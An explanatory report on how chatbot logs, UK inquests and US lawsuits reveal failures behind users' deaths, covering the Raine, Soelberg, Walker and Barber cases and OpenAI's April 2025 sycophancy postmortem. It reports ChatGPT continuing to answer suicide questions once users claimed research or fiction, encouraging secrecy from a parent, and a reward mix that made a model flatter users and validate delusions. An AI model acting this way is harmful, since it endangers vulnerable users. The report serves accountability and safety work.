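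Molly's father, Ian Russell, called the companies' response "underwhelming and unsurprising". The inquest probably had more effect on the law than on the platforms. Parliament was then debating the Online Safety Act, and bereaved families persuaded Parliament to add a power that would help coroners get a dead child's data.

### Leo Barber

Leo Barber, a 16-year-old from south London, died on 28 November 2023 while under the care of crisis mental health services. That August he had used his Gmail address to join an online forum where people discuss suicide. His inquest ended on 18 September 2025, almost 22 months after his death.

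In *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), a report to Google, assistant coroner Edmund Gritt said he saw no forum posts that directly encouraged Leo to end his life. He thought Leo had joined the forum because he was already having suicidal thoughts. But he found that other members' apparent approval had probably reinforced Leo's decision, and so contributed to his death. The inquest also criticised Leo's mental health care, as the title of Garden Court North Chambers' *Inquest into self-inflicted death of 16-year-old Leo Barber finds missed opportunity* indicates. A chatbot company would find it hard to make such a specific finding about its own product, and harder still to get others to believe it.

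Gritt had tried to use the new power by sending a notice to Ofcom, the communications regulator, asking it to obtain evidence of Leo's online activity from Google. Google supplied nothing through Ofcom. Police could look into the forum only because Leo's parents gave them his likely usernames and passwords.

One of Gritt's concerns was therefore the missing data itself. He reasoned that inquests, taken together, reduce the risk of future deaths, so anything that obstructs them adds to the risk. He took no position on whether Google was right about the law.

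Google (2025) replied on 3 December, a day before the deadline, in a letter marked "Confidential" that the judiciary has since published. It said that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts when a provider may disclose the content of stored messages, applied because a US company, Google LLC, controls British users' data. Google did not think any of the Act's exceptions fitted. It said it had told Ofcom that it could not comply with a formal notice "if one had been issued", which suggests that Ofcom may never have sent one. Google pointed to other routes, such as a US court order, and said it was discussing the problem with Ofcom and the government.

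In the letter, Google explains why it gave no data, but it offers no new action on that point and no timetable. It spends more than a page on how Google Search handles suicide, though it notes that the coroner had not suggested Leo found the forum through Search. In an earlier reply to another coroner, Google (2023) said that Search would no longer suggest a particular site's name as users typed. Outsiders could test that change in a minute if they knew the name, but the published letter omits it for safety.

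The *Duty of Candour letter* (2025) from the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity founded by Molly Russell's family, uses Leo's case to argue that technology firms should have a legal duty to be open with official investigations. Such a duty might discourage companies from delaying, but it would not by itself remove a conflict with American law.

OpenAI is also American and could raise the same objection, though its position may be weaker. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose a message if the intended recipient consents. OpenAI might count as the intended recipient, because ChatGPT users write to its own product rather than to other people through it, as Gmail users do through Google. Courts do not appear to have settled the point.

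### Luca Walker

Luca Walker died on 4 May 2025, aged 16, and his inquest took place in Winchester on 31 March 2026. His parents said they had known nothing of his struggles. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for ‘most successful’ way* (2026) reports that the court also heard about a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school, which had affected his mental health.

Police examined Luca's phone and found a ChatGPT conversation from the night he died. Detective Sergeant Garry Knight told the inquest that the chatbot had suggested sources of help, but that Luca got around this by saying his questions were for research, and that ChatGPT then answered them. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, gave ChatGPT some credit for seeming to question why Luca was asking, but said "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation".

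That evidence is enough for another company to recognise the failure and start testing for it. But the phone would not have shown whether OpenAI's filters had flagged the messages, whether anyone had reviewed them, or what hidden instructions ChatGPT was following. Only OpenAI could provide those facts. Hampshire is not on Ofcom's list of the coroner areas that had asked for its help by the end of May 2026, so Wilkinson does not seem to have gone through Ofcom. He could still have written to OpenAI directly.

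Wilkinson said he was concerned about the effect of AI software but, The Guardian reports, felt unable to act because its scope was growing. The law allowed him to send a report about a danger that had not caused Luca's death to any organisation with the power to reduce it, without proposing a solution. He was also entitled to conclude that a report would achieve little, though another coroner might reasonably have disagreed. If he had written to OpenAI, the company would have had to say within 56 days what it had done about users who claim to be doing research, or why it was doing nothing. Instead, OpenAI gave reporters a general statement that it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

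By the time of the inquest, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and updated it for conversations about suicide. This matters because, under the guidance, a report serves no purpose once the recipient has taken appropriate action. A chatbot company can nearly always tell a coroner that it has replaced the model, since inquests take months or years and companies release new models much faster. The coroner would then have to judge whether the new model had fixed the problem.

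No coroner's report to a chatbot company about its chatbot appears to have been published by early December 2026. Google makes a chatbot, but the Barber report concerned a forum and account data.

### Keeping a dead child's data

Companies may delete an unused account before a coroner learns that it existed. Since 30 September 2025, a coroner investigating a child's death has been able to ask Ofcom for a data preservation notice. A company that receives one must keep any information it holds about the child and take steps without delay to stop any deletion. According to the Chief Coroner's guidance, *Obtaining Information Regarding the Use of Online Services* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), the notice lasts a year, and coroners can extend it by up to six months at a time, as often as they need.

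The notice only preserves the data. To see it, the coroner has to ask the company or use section 101 of the Online Safety Act, which lets Ofcom demand it. Section 101 covers what the child saw, how they came to see it, what they did with it and what they wrote. An earlier proposal would have preserved data only if the coroner suspected suicide. 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights welcomes Data Bill changes on access to data for child inquests* describes how the government dropped that condition.

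| Route | Deaths covered | What the coroner gets | Use through Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 5 notice to the company | Any | Documents or testimony, mainly from within England and Wales | Does not go through Ofcom |
| Data preservation notice | Children | A hold on deletion | 119 requests by 29 May 2026 |
| Section 101 information notice | Children | The data itself | 13 requests from April 2024 to 29 May 2026 |
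| Section 163 report | Any | A report by Ofcom | None by July 2026 |

Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) lists 26 preservation requests from coroners in the last three months of 2025 and 93 in the first five months of 2026, with none in April or May. The 119 requests came from only 18 coroner areas. Ofcom appears to count each service separately, so they probably concern far fewer than 119 children.

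Ofcom also says that every service complied with its preservation notices, and that every service it asked for information under section 101 supplied at least some. That is hard to reconcile with Leo Barber's case. Ofcom lists one request for information from South London in 2025, but Gritt received nothing from Google. Ofcom may have counted only formal notices, in which case its figures would leave out any company that said in advance it would refuse. Outsiders cannot check whether this is what happened, because Ofcom's reply does not name the services.

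A notice to preserve a child's data covers information relating to the child, which should include the messages and probably any safety flags on the account. It would be a stretch to read it as an order to keep the model that wrote the replies. *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, advises health organisations that use AI to keep version histories, audit trails and usage logs. A coroner trying to understand a chatbot's reply would need the same records.

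### A duty to tell Ofcom, not yet in force

Under the current rules, someone has to think to ask about a service, because the coroner must tell Ofcom which services the child may have used. Parents like Luca Walker's may not know which ones their child used.

An independent investigator can reach a poor answer if nobody collects the evidence. Ellen Roome campaigned for an automatic system after her 14-year-old son, Jools Sweeney, died in April 2022. The final hearing of his inquest took less than half an hour. Solicitors Journal's *Roome v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* reports that the police officer in charge had no training in digital forensics and had looked through Jools's iPhone by hand. TikTok refused the officer's request for data without a court order, which she could not get because she was not investigating a serious enough offence. In July 2026 the High Court ordered a fresh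 inquest, partly because of these gaps in the evidence.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, contains the change that Roome wanted. Under section 247, a senior coroner will have five working days to notify Ofcom after learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless the death needs no investigation or the child's internet use is clearly irrelevant. The notification will prompt Ofcom to have companies preserve the child's data, initially for six months instead of a year.

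The duty was not in force in late July 2026. The only part of section 247 that had started, on 29 June, was a technical provision about how ministers may write the regulations. The regulations can specify services that must receive a notice even if no coroner has named them. If they left out the main chatbots, a case like Luca's would be missed, because his parents would have had no reason to mention ChatGPT.

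### Chatbots and adults outside the rules

Ofcom's duty to issue preservation notices applies to services regulated by the Online Safety Act, although Ofcom's *Statement* notes that it also has the power to send them to certain others. The Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users can encounter one another's content. Character.AI falls within it because users share the characters they create. ChatGPT can search the web, which probably brings at least that function within the Act. An app that only lets one person talk to one chatbot, and doesn't search the web or produce pornography, may fall outside it. OpenAI could also argue that a private ChatGPT conversation with no web search is not use of a regulated service.

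Ministers can now close that gap because, as the law firm Wiggin explains, the 2026 Act lets them make regulations to reduce harms from AI-generated content. Until they do, a coroner who wants to argue about a chatbot's data may first have to argue about whether the law covers chatbots.

A larger omission is that neither preservation notices nor section 101 covers anyone who died at 18 or over. Many of the people whose families are suing OpenAI were adults. Coroners can ask Ofcom for a report on an adult's death under section 163, but Ofcom cannot use section 101 to collect the person's data for that report.

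An inquest in Bolton examined the death of a 23-year-old woman who had been dead for about a year when her body was found, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*, a machine-written news summary. The last activity on her phone was a set of messages asking ChatGPT for help. A pathologist could not determine why she had died, and the inquest recorded an open conclusion. Her messages were still on the phone, but the coroner could not have asked Ofcom to make OpenAI keep any record it had of how its systems had assessed them.

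### What inquests could add to a company's own account

A coroner can settle points that a company and a family would otherwise dispute for years. OpenAI and Adam Raine's family, for example, still disagree about what his chats show. A coroner who had the full conversation could establish what it contained and, on the balance of probabilities, whether it contributed to his death. Readers would have more reason to trust these findings than an account published by either side.

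But an inquest is too slow to serve as a warning. The three teenagers' inquests ended between 11 months and nearly five years after their deaths, while a US medical device maker has 30 days to report a death. An inquest also covers only one death, and whether the company has to answer publicly depends on the individual coroner.

A developer can use the format without waiting for a coroner. It could state the concern in neutral words, say what it has done, what it will still do and by when, and explain why it has decided against any other action. Where the law allows, it could also hand over a dead user's records without resisting the investigator's request.

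In the United States, nobody is likely to ask a company for such an answer, because public inquests are rare and there is no national equivalent of the British report that obliges a company to reply. County or state coroners and medical examiners certify the cause of death and classify the death as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. State teams review children's deaths to find ways of preventing more, but they generally meet in confidence and publish findings that combine cases. Most of what the public knows about Adam Raine's conversations has therefore come from the two sides of a lawsuit.

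## Conversation logs: what they show and how much to publish

Adam Raine's parents counted the messages about suicide in his conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI counted the times ChatGPT told him to seek help in those same conversations. The counts can both be accurate, but neither shows the order of the messages or what ChatGPT wrote next.

### What a log can and cannot establish

A conversation log shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, in what order and when. Families often find it by chance. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines say that ChatGPT's part in Adam's death would have stayed hidden if they had not searched his devices. Months after Sophie Rottenberg died, a friend asked to see her laptop, and her mother, Laura Reiley, learned that Sophie had been confiding in ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

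The chat history on a user's laptop is usually only part of the record. The company may also have the scores its safety filters gave each message, the replies those filters blocked, the model version and a list of the staff who viewed the account. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages alone would not have shown that OpenAI's reviewers had considered calling the police.

The Raine complaint includes filter scores as well as messages. The scores come from OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that rates text and images for danger. The complaint says the tool analysed everything Adam sent, in real time, but the paragraphs that report the scores don't explain how the lawyers got them. OpenAI also offers the tool to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run Adam's saved messages through it after he died. In that case, the scores would show what the tool could detect, but only OpenAI's records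 could show what its live systems did at the time.

The last image Adam uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm risk, although he had been writing about suicide for months. This suggests that the image filter judged the picture without the conversation around it. The score is useful to other developers because they can test their own filters for the same weakness.

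A log is much weaker evidence of what the user was thinking. People joke and exaggerate with chatbots and hide things from them, as they do with each other. According to the complaint, four days before he died, Adam described a plan set for months later. OpenAI points out that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. The log can prove that he typed this, but not that he reached out or how anyone responded.

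The log also leaves out whatever happened elsewhere, including any conversations the user had on another account or with a different chatbot. It may be missing conversations the user deleted, and it may include messages from someone else who used the same device.

A log also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Reiley told WKBW that nobody can know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she had not had ChatGPT.

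### How both sides' counts can be right

| What was counted | Number | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 | The Raines' complaint |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 | The Raines' complaint |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 | The Raines' complaint |
| Flagged messages that scored above 50% | 181 | The Raines' complaint |
| Flagged messages that scored above 90% | 23 | The Raines' complaint |
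| Times ChatGPT directed Adam to help | More than 100 | OpenAI's answer |
| ChatGPT's warnings against suicide | 74 | The Washington Post's analysis |

In the complaint, the Raines stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. But chatbots tend to write much longer messages than their users. If Adam typed 20 words at a time and ChatGPT answered with 120, the two mentioned suicide equally often per word.

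The number of flagged messages depends on the threshold. More than half of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less. With a threshold of 90%, the lawyers would have reported 23 from the same conversations.

OpenAI's count also depends on a definition. MLex reports that it covers referrals to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", so suggesting that Adam talk to someone he knew would probably count. The Post's figure, repeated in The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, covers warnings against suicide, which may be why it is lower.

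The family acknowledges that ChatGPT referred Adam to help. His father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chat, the Oman Observer reports. The complaint says that ChatGPT answered Adam's most explicit statements by gently suggesting that he reach out, and then continued the conversation.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT suggested on 27 March 2025 that Adam get medical attention, and a few hours later told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain. OpenAI could fairly count the first reply as a referral to help, and the second would not reduce that count. A search for "suicide" would also miss the second reply, which, as quoted, doesn't contain the word.

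The timing of the referrals matters as much as their content, and OpenAI's total doesn't show it. According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If ChatGPT gave 100 referrals, spread evenly over the 19 weeks from the start of December until Adam's death, it gave about five a week. That would be roughly two for every flagged message in December but only one for every four in April, so the safeguard would have fallen far behind as the danger grew. It would have held up much better if referrals had risen in step with flagged messages.

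The order of the messages could also help show whether Adam or ChatGPT first suggested the way around the safeguards. OpenAI argues that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The Raines quote an exchange in which ChatGPT first suggested that he might be asking for fiction. When ChatGPT later resisted answering a question and gave crisis resources, Adam said he was building a character, and it answered.

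A few quoted exchanges can't show whether ChatGPT introduced the excuse that the requests were for fiction or Adam had already been using it for weeks. If ChatGPT introduced it, other developers should test whether their own chatbots offer users a way past the rules. If Adam was already using it, they should concentrate on how their chatbots handle false claims about fiction.

### The fight over Adam Raine's transcripts

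In November 2025 OpenAI gave the court Adam's full transcripts under seal and said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. In December his family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

Later that month, the Post reported that the full conversations in the wrongful death cases against OpenAI were still not public. According to the passage quoted by Currier (2025), the Raines' lawyers had shared an "analysis" of Adam's account with the newspaper, but the Free Press Journal reports that they shared the account data. With the data, reporters could have counted the warnings themselves instead of relying on one side's count.

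No ruling on Adam's transcripts appears to have been published by early December 2026. The public still relies on excerpts, nearly a year after his family chose to open most of the record.

The closest ruling is the December 2026 order to release most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's logs. According to The Canadian Press, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley called OpenAI's "blanket" request for secrecy particularly inappropriate because the press had already published much of the material. She set the release for 8 December but allowed the parties to withhold conversations with practical guidance on making weapons or explosives.

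The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case. A federal ruling on a shooter's logs doesn't bind the state court handling the Raine case, and Adam's family has a much stronger claim to privacy than anyone asserted for the shooter.

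### The Soelberg log

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker from Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed the first that December, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025).

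The bank says OpenAI refused to give it Soelberg's full chat history. Fortune (2025) reports that the public chats contain no specific conversation about Soelberg killing himself or his mother. The unpublished chats would be informative whatever they contain. If he discussed violence in them, outsiders would want to know whether OpenAI's filters reacted. If he didn't, a filter that looks for threats had nothing to find, and other companies need to test whether their chatbots reinforce delusions.

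According to the plaintiff's complaint, as reported by Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement to justify its refusal. A reasonable argument for OpenAI's position is that the bank represents the woman Soelberg killed, not Soelberg, whose conversations it wants. A company that gave a user's chats to anyone with a serious grievance could not keep its users' conversations private.

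But the administrator of Soelberg's own estate, Emily Lyons, also sued, in federal court and with different lawyers. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause her case because of the bank's suit, and Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. The state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's killing, while the federal case centres on Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026).

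Seeborg did not decide who may see the log, and no public ruling on that question appears to have followed. Both suits are continuing, so both legal teams can demand the log in discovery. Courts can order disclosure quickly when they think the need is urgent. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that, that same April, a California judge gave OpenAI until the 17th to hand over a living man's logs in a suit filed on the 9th. The woman who sued said the man was a danger to her, and the judge ordered the logs sent to her legal team, not to the public.

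### Privacy law after a death

Neither the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor British data protection law covers the personal data of the dead, but EU member states can make their own rules. Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions about their data.

Living people mentioned in the conversations keep their rights. Adam wrote about his mother and brother, and the complaint repeats what ChatGPT said about them. Other users might describe a friend's illness or accuse a relative of abuse. A company that publishes a transcript has to consider these people, most of whom don't know they are in it.

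In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI raised the Stored Communications Act, the US law that Google had cited in Leo Barber's case. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This ruling is narrower than finding that the Act doesn't apply, and another court might hear a better argument.

Even if the Act does cover chatbots, it allows a company to disclose conversations with consent but doesn't require it to. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the people managing a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf to the release of his emails.

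Most US states have also adopted a version of a model law on digital estates, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under the model law, an executor can generally obtain the content of private communications only if the dead person consented, for instance in a will or an account setting. The executor can obtain other digital files more easily, unless the person prohibited it.

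The drafters of the model law had things like emails and photographs in mind, so it isn't clear how the law classifies a conversation with a chatbot. The law takes its definition of communications from the Stored Communications Act, so a ChatGPT conversation might count as an ordinary file if it falls outside that Act. Lyons could then get Soelberg's log more easily than his email. The bank could not get the log this way, because Adams was not the account holder.

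Ofcom's *Supporting bereaved parents to get the answers they need from online services* (2025) announced draft guidance on the duties some online services have to British parents whose child has died, with a consultation open until 23 March 2026. Ofcom expects a service to explain in its terms how parents can request information and what proof they need, and to reply in good time. It also wants services to offer a helpline or similar support and a simple complaints process.

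These rules govern how a company deals with parents, and it might still refuse to give them anything beyond a clear explanation of why. They apply only to services that the Online Safety Act covers, and some chatbots may fall outside it. On the same day, Ofcom published final guidance on what a company must keep once it receives a data preservation notice.

### The risk to other people

Publishing a log can also endanger strangers. In a 2020 BMJ paper, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of suicide reporting. After coverage of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by about 13% (plausible range 8% to 18%). When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30% (range 18% to 44%). General reporting about suicide was not associated with a rise.

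One suicide can be followed by many more. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) estimated that the US had 1,841 more suicides than expected in the five months from August 2014, when the actor Robin Williams died, an increase of about 10%.

Studies like these compare the number of deaths before and after the coverage. They can't show that the people who died had seen it, and something else may have changed at the same time. A technical account of an unnamed user's death would also attract far less attention than news of a film star's death. Still, the finding about methods is a good reason to take particular care with chatbot transcripts, because a transcript can explain a method in detail to a person in despair, while a newspaper may give it only a sentence.

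A chatbot company could adopt the Chief Coroner's redaction list almost unchanged. Before publishing a coroner's report, she usually removes any information that is not commonly known and could help someone cause a death, including novel products, how the person obtained them, the amounts involved, the mechanism, and relevant websites and places. She also removes the names and contact details of everyone except the person who died.

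She may leave a detail in if removing it would "significantly inhibit" the public's understanding of the lesson. If the necessary redactions would make a report impossible to follow, she can publish a short note on its topic instead. Corley made a similar choice when she withheld the guidance on weapons but kept the exchanges central to the case.

The Raines' public complaint quotes ChatGPT's replies about suicide methods at length. Under the Chief Coroner's list, a developer would leave out those passages but keep the dates, counts and filter scores. An engineer needs to know that ChatGPT gave information about methods after first refusing, but not what the information was.

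A developer should leave the dead person's name out of the list unless the family wants it included. It should also withhold the exact wording that got past a safeguard until it has fixed the fault, and describe the general approach instead.

### Five degrees of disclosure

A company can choose among several ways to share what a log contains.

| Form of disclosure | What outsiders gain | What it exposes | Main weakness |
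|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | A way to check any claim about the conversation | The user's private life, other people and dangerous replies | Few people will read all of it |
| Agreed excerpts | The exact wording of important replies | Selected private passages | Readers cannot see what the parties left out |
| Coded timeline | The order of warning signs, filter reactions and replies | Little beyond the pattern | Readers have to trust the coding |
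| Aggregate features | Totals, lengths and rates | Very little | The order disappears |
| Access for vetted researchers | An independent reading of the full log | Everything, but to a few people | The public sees only the conclusions |

Reiley gave NPR her daughter's log, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages and would take about 60 hours to read at two minutes a page. She chose a reader she trusted to go through it, so she did not have to publish every page online.

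Excerpts that the family and the company agree on would be better than those each side in the Raine case has quoted on its own, but both sides might want to leave out the same passage. A family may not want to publish a user's messages about an argument at home, and the company may be glad to omit the chatbot's harmful reply.

Aggregate features from a single log have the same problem as the Raine counts, but they are much more useful across many logs. A company that searched millions of conversations could report, without quoting anyone, how often its crisis messages stop appearing while warning signs continue.

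The copyright litigation against OpenAI offers a rough precedent for vetted access. In a December court filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that handing 20 million chat logs to the plaintiffs and their experts would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information" a US district court had ever ordered. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection. The National Law Review notes that he distinguished ChatGPT users from people on wiretapped calls because the users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI. It advises companies to expect courts to protect users' privacy by removing identifying details and restricting who can use the data, rather than by letting companies withhold everything.

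Removing Adam Raine's name from his conversation logs would do little to protect his privacy, since any researcher would recognise the case. Access to logs from such a well-known case would require strict limits on copying and quotation. The company also shouldn't choose the researchers by itself, because it could pick people who were unlikely to criticise it.

### A coded timeline for an invented death

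A coded timeline gives a short description of each message's type in place of its text. The example below covers the longest conversation of the imaginary user of version 4.2. That version's safety filter could read only her latest 20 messages. The timeline counts only her messages, each of which received one reply.

| User's messages | Time since start | What the user expressed | Safety filter | Chatbot's replies |
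|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0:00–0:41 | Low mood | No reaction | Supportive |
| 31 | 0:43 | Suicidal intent | Reacted | Crisis message |
| 32–50 | 0:44–1:10 | Six vague references to dying | Reacted to all six | Six crisis messages |
| 51–118 | 1:11–2:45 | 22 vague references to dying | No reaction | Sympathetic; no crisis message |
| 119 | 2:46 | Has told nobody how she feels | No reaction | Encouraged secrecy, against the company's rules |
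| 120–170 | 2:48–4:02 | 18 vague references to dying | No reaction | Sympathetic; no crisis message |

The company could truthfully say that its chatbot had directed her to help seven times, and her family that it had missed 40 references to dying. The timeline shows that all seven crisis messages came in the first 70 minutes and none in the remaining three hours.

The timeline also gives an engineer a strong clue to the cause, even though it includes none of her words. The filter stopped reacting at message 51, exactly 20 messages after she expressed suicidal intent in message 31. A filter that checks only the latest 20 messages would no longer have included message 31 from that point on.

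Other developers could recognise this failure in their own products. They could also test for it, because they know the version, the length of the conversation, the kind of messages she sent and the crisis message that should have appeared. A few invented sample messages would help them reproduce what the company calls a "vague reference".

They can't learn from the timeline how common the failure is, because it describes only one conversation. They could try the same pattern on version 4.3, but to check the fix they would still need the company's test results and access to both versions. The company would also have to add a note on what remains unknown, such as whether she used another chatbot that night and whether the replies affected what she did.

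The times and the filter's reactions come directly from the company's systems, but someone has to judge what counts as a vague reference or a harmful reply. When OpenAI's clinicians rated replies in difficult conversations in 2025, they agreed on only 71% to 77%. If two people coded these 170 replies and agreed on 75%, they would disagree about more than 40. The company should publish the coding rules and the level of agreement, and let an independent clinician compare the timeline with the full log.

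The developer should also explain why it chose this conversation. A user may have had hundreds of conversations, and a developer could publish an accurate timeline of one in which everything worked.

### Who should decide

Companies sometimes cite privacy as a reason to publish nothing, but the legal case for that is fairly weak when the family consents. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, the Stored Communications Act has an exception for consent, and Corley was not persuaded that the Act applies to ChatGPT at all. OpenAI has also described a user's private history when this helped its defence. Its public answer, quoted by Bloomberg Law, referred to Adam's "recurring suicidal thoughts and ideations" from before he used ChatGPT. A defendant has to be able to answer allegations, but it is hard to argue that OpenAI could properly publish this history and not the filter's behaviour.

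Privacy is a better objection to releasing the full transcript. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT things she had told no one else, and no one could ask her whether her mother, let alone a radio network, should read them. Doctors' duty of confidentiality generally continues after a patient dies, partly so that living patients will keep talking to them. People who expect strangers to read their chats after they die may be less willing to ask for help.

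A family's consent isn't enough to justify publishing the full log. Parents can't consent for their child's friends, or for a stranger who might copy a method described in it. They may also have interests of their own. If a teenager wrote that a parent was hurting them, that parent should not control what happens to the log.

Relatives may also disagree. Soelberg's estate might want to publish conversations that show how ill he was, while those who speak for his mother might object to publishing his delusions about her. Their positions could as easily be reversed.

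It would be sensible to divide decisions about what to publish among different people. A company doesn't need permission to name the model version, say that a filter failed or publish its test results, as long as it doesn't identify the user. A specialist in suicide prevention should be able to remove dangerous details, even if the family or the company objects.

The company should put the user's wishes first when deciding whether to publish what the user wrote. Google and Apple already let account holders choose someone to receive their data after they die, and a chatbot company could add a similar setting that also lets users say whether their messages may be published. Most people would probably never use it. If the user left no instruction, the closest relatives should decide whether to release excerpts, and a judge or coroner should settle serious disputes. While the relatives disagree,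 the company could still publish a coded timeline without the user's name, unless press coverage has made the user easy to identify. In that case, it should describe only the fault and the test results until someone independent has weighed the objections.

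## Model versions, policy changes and root causes

An engineer can use the coded timeline to work out what was wrong with the imaginary company's safety filter, but not why the company built it that way or why nobody noticed the fault before the user died.

### Symptom, mechanism and root cause

A symptom is the failure as a user or investigator sees it. In the imaginary case, the symptom was that the crisis message stopped appearing. The mechanism is the process that produced the symptom, here a filter that ignored everything more than 20 messages old. A root cause is a condition in design, training, testing or operation without which the failure would probably not have happened.

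The imaginary company might find several root causes. Perhaps its engineers made the filter check less of each conversation so that replies would be faster, and its testers used only conversations of fewer than 20 messages. Perhaps nobody had set up an alarm for when crisis messages stop but warning signs continue. A different choice in any of these cases would probably have prevented the failure or caught it early. If the company repairs the filter but doesn't change its tests, the next fault in long conversations will reach users too.

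The Tumbler Ridge case also involved two weaknesses that needed separate fixes, one in OpenAI's criteria for calling the police and one in its detection of banned users who return.

A root cause in this sense explains why the product failed, which may not be why the person died.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's fullest public explanation of a root cause, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), concerns a model update rather than a named death. On 24 and 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine died, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published the explanation a week later.

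OpenAI shapes its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

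OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.68, and training begins to favour flattery.

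Most of the tests before release looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares it with the old one, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. No test specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

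By Sunday 27 April, staff could see problems in the model's behaviour. They changed its hidden instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised that behavioural problems could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, take testers' impressions more seriously, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

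In a commentary on OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published under the same title, the software developer Willison (2025) compared the post to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. He had called OpenAI's first post on the subject "relatively thin". The later one deserves the comparison because OpenAI disclosed not only the mechanism, a faulty mix of rewards, but also a missing test and its decision to trust users' reactions over its testers' doubts.

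Journalists later added details that OpenAI had left out. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the new version did best in A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned against releasing it. OpenAI had written only that users seemed to like the new version. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it, so other developers would have learned more if OpenAI had said that the measure was how often users came back.

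The trouble also seems to have begun before the April update. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the rollback restored the March version, which had its own sycophancy problems. Adam died before the April update, so it cannot have affected him, but he may well have been using the version OpenAI later restored in his last weeks.

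Another developer could recognise this failure from OpenAI's account and would know to examine any reward based on users' ratings. Testing for it would be harder, because OpenAI published no test conversations and had withdrawn the faulty version from ChatGPT. It also did not say how common the bad replies were. Users could see that the rollback had happened, but outsiders still have no way to check whether a tester's doubts can now stop a launch. OpenAI was frank about what it did not know. For example, it wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

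### What "degrade" leaves out

OpenAI's explanation in August 2025, that safety training "may degrade" in long conversations, mostly restates the symptom without identifying its cause. The weights that training produces stay the same throughout a conversation, and only the text the model processes changes.

In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) had already explained that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The system then cuts some of the text, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what the model can still see. An early mention of suicide might be lost this way. OpenAI did not say in August whether this had happened.

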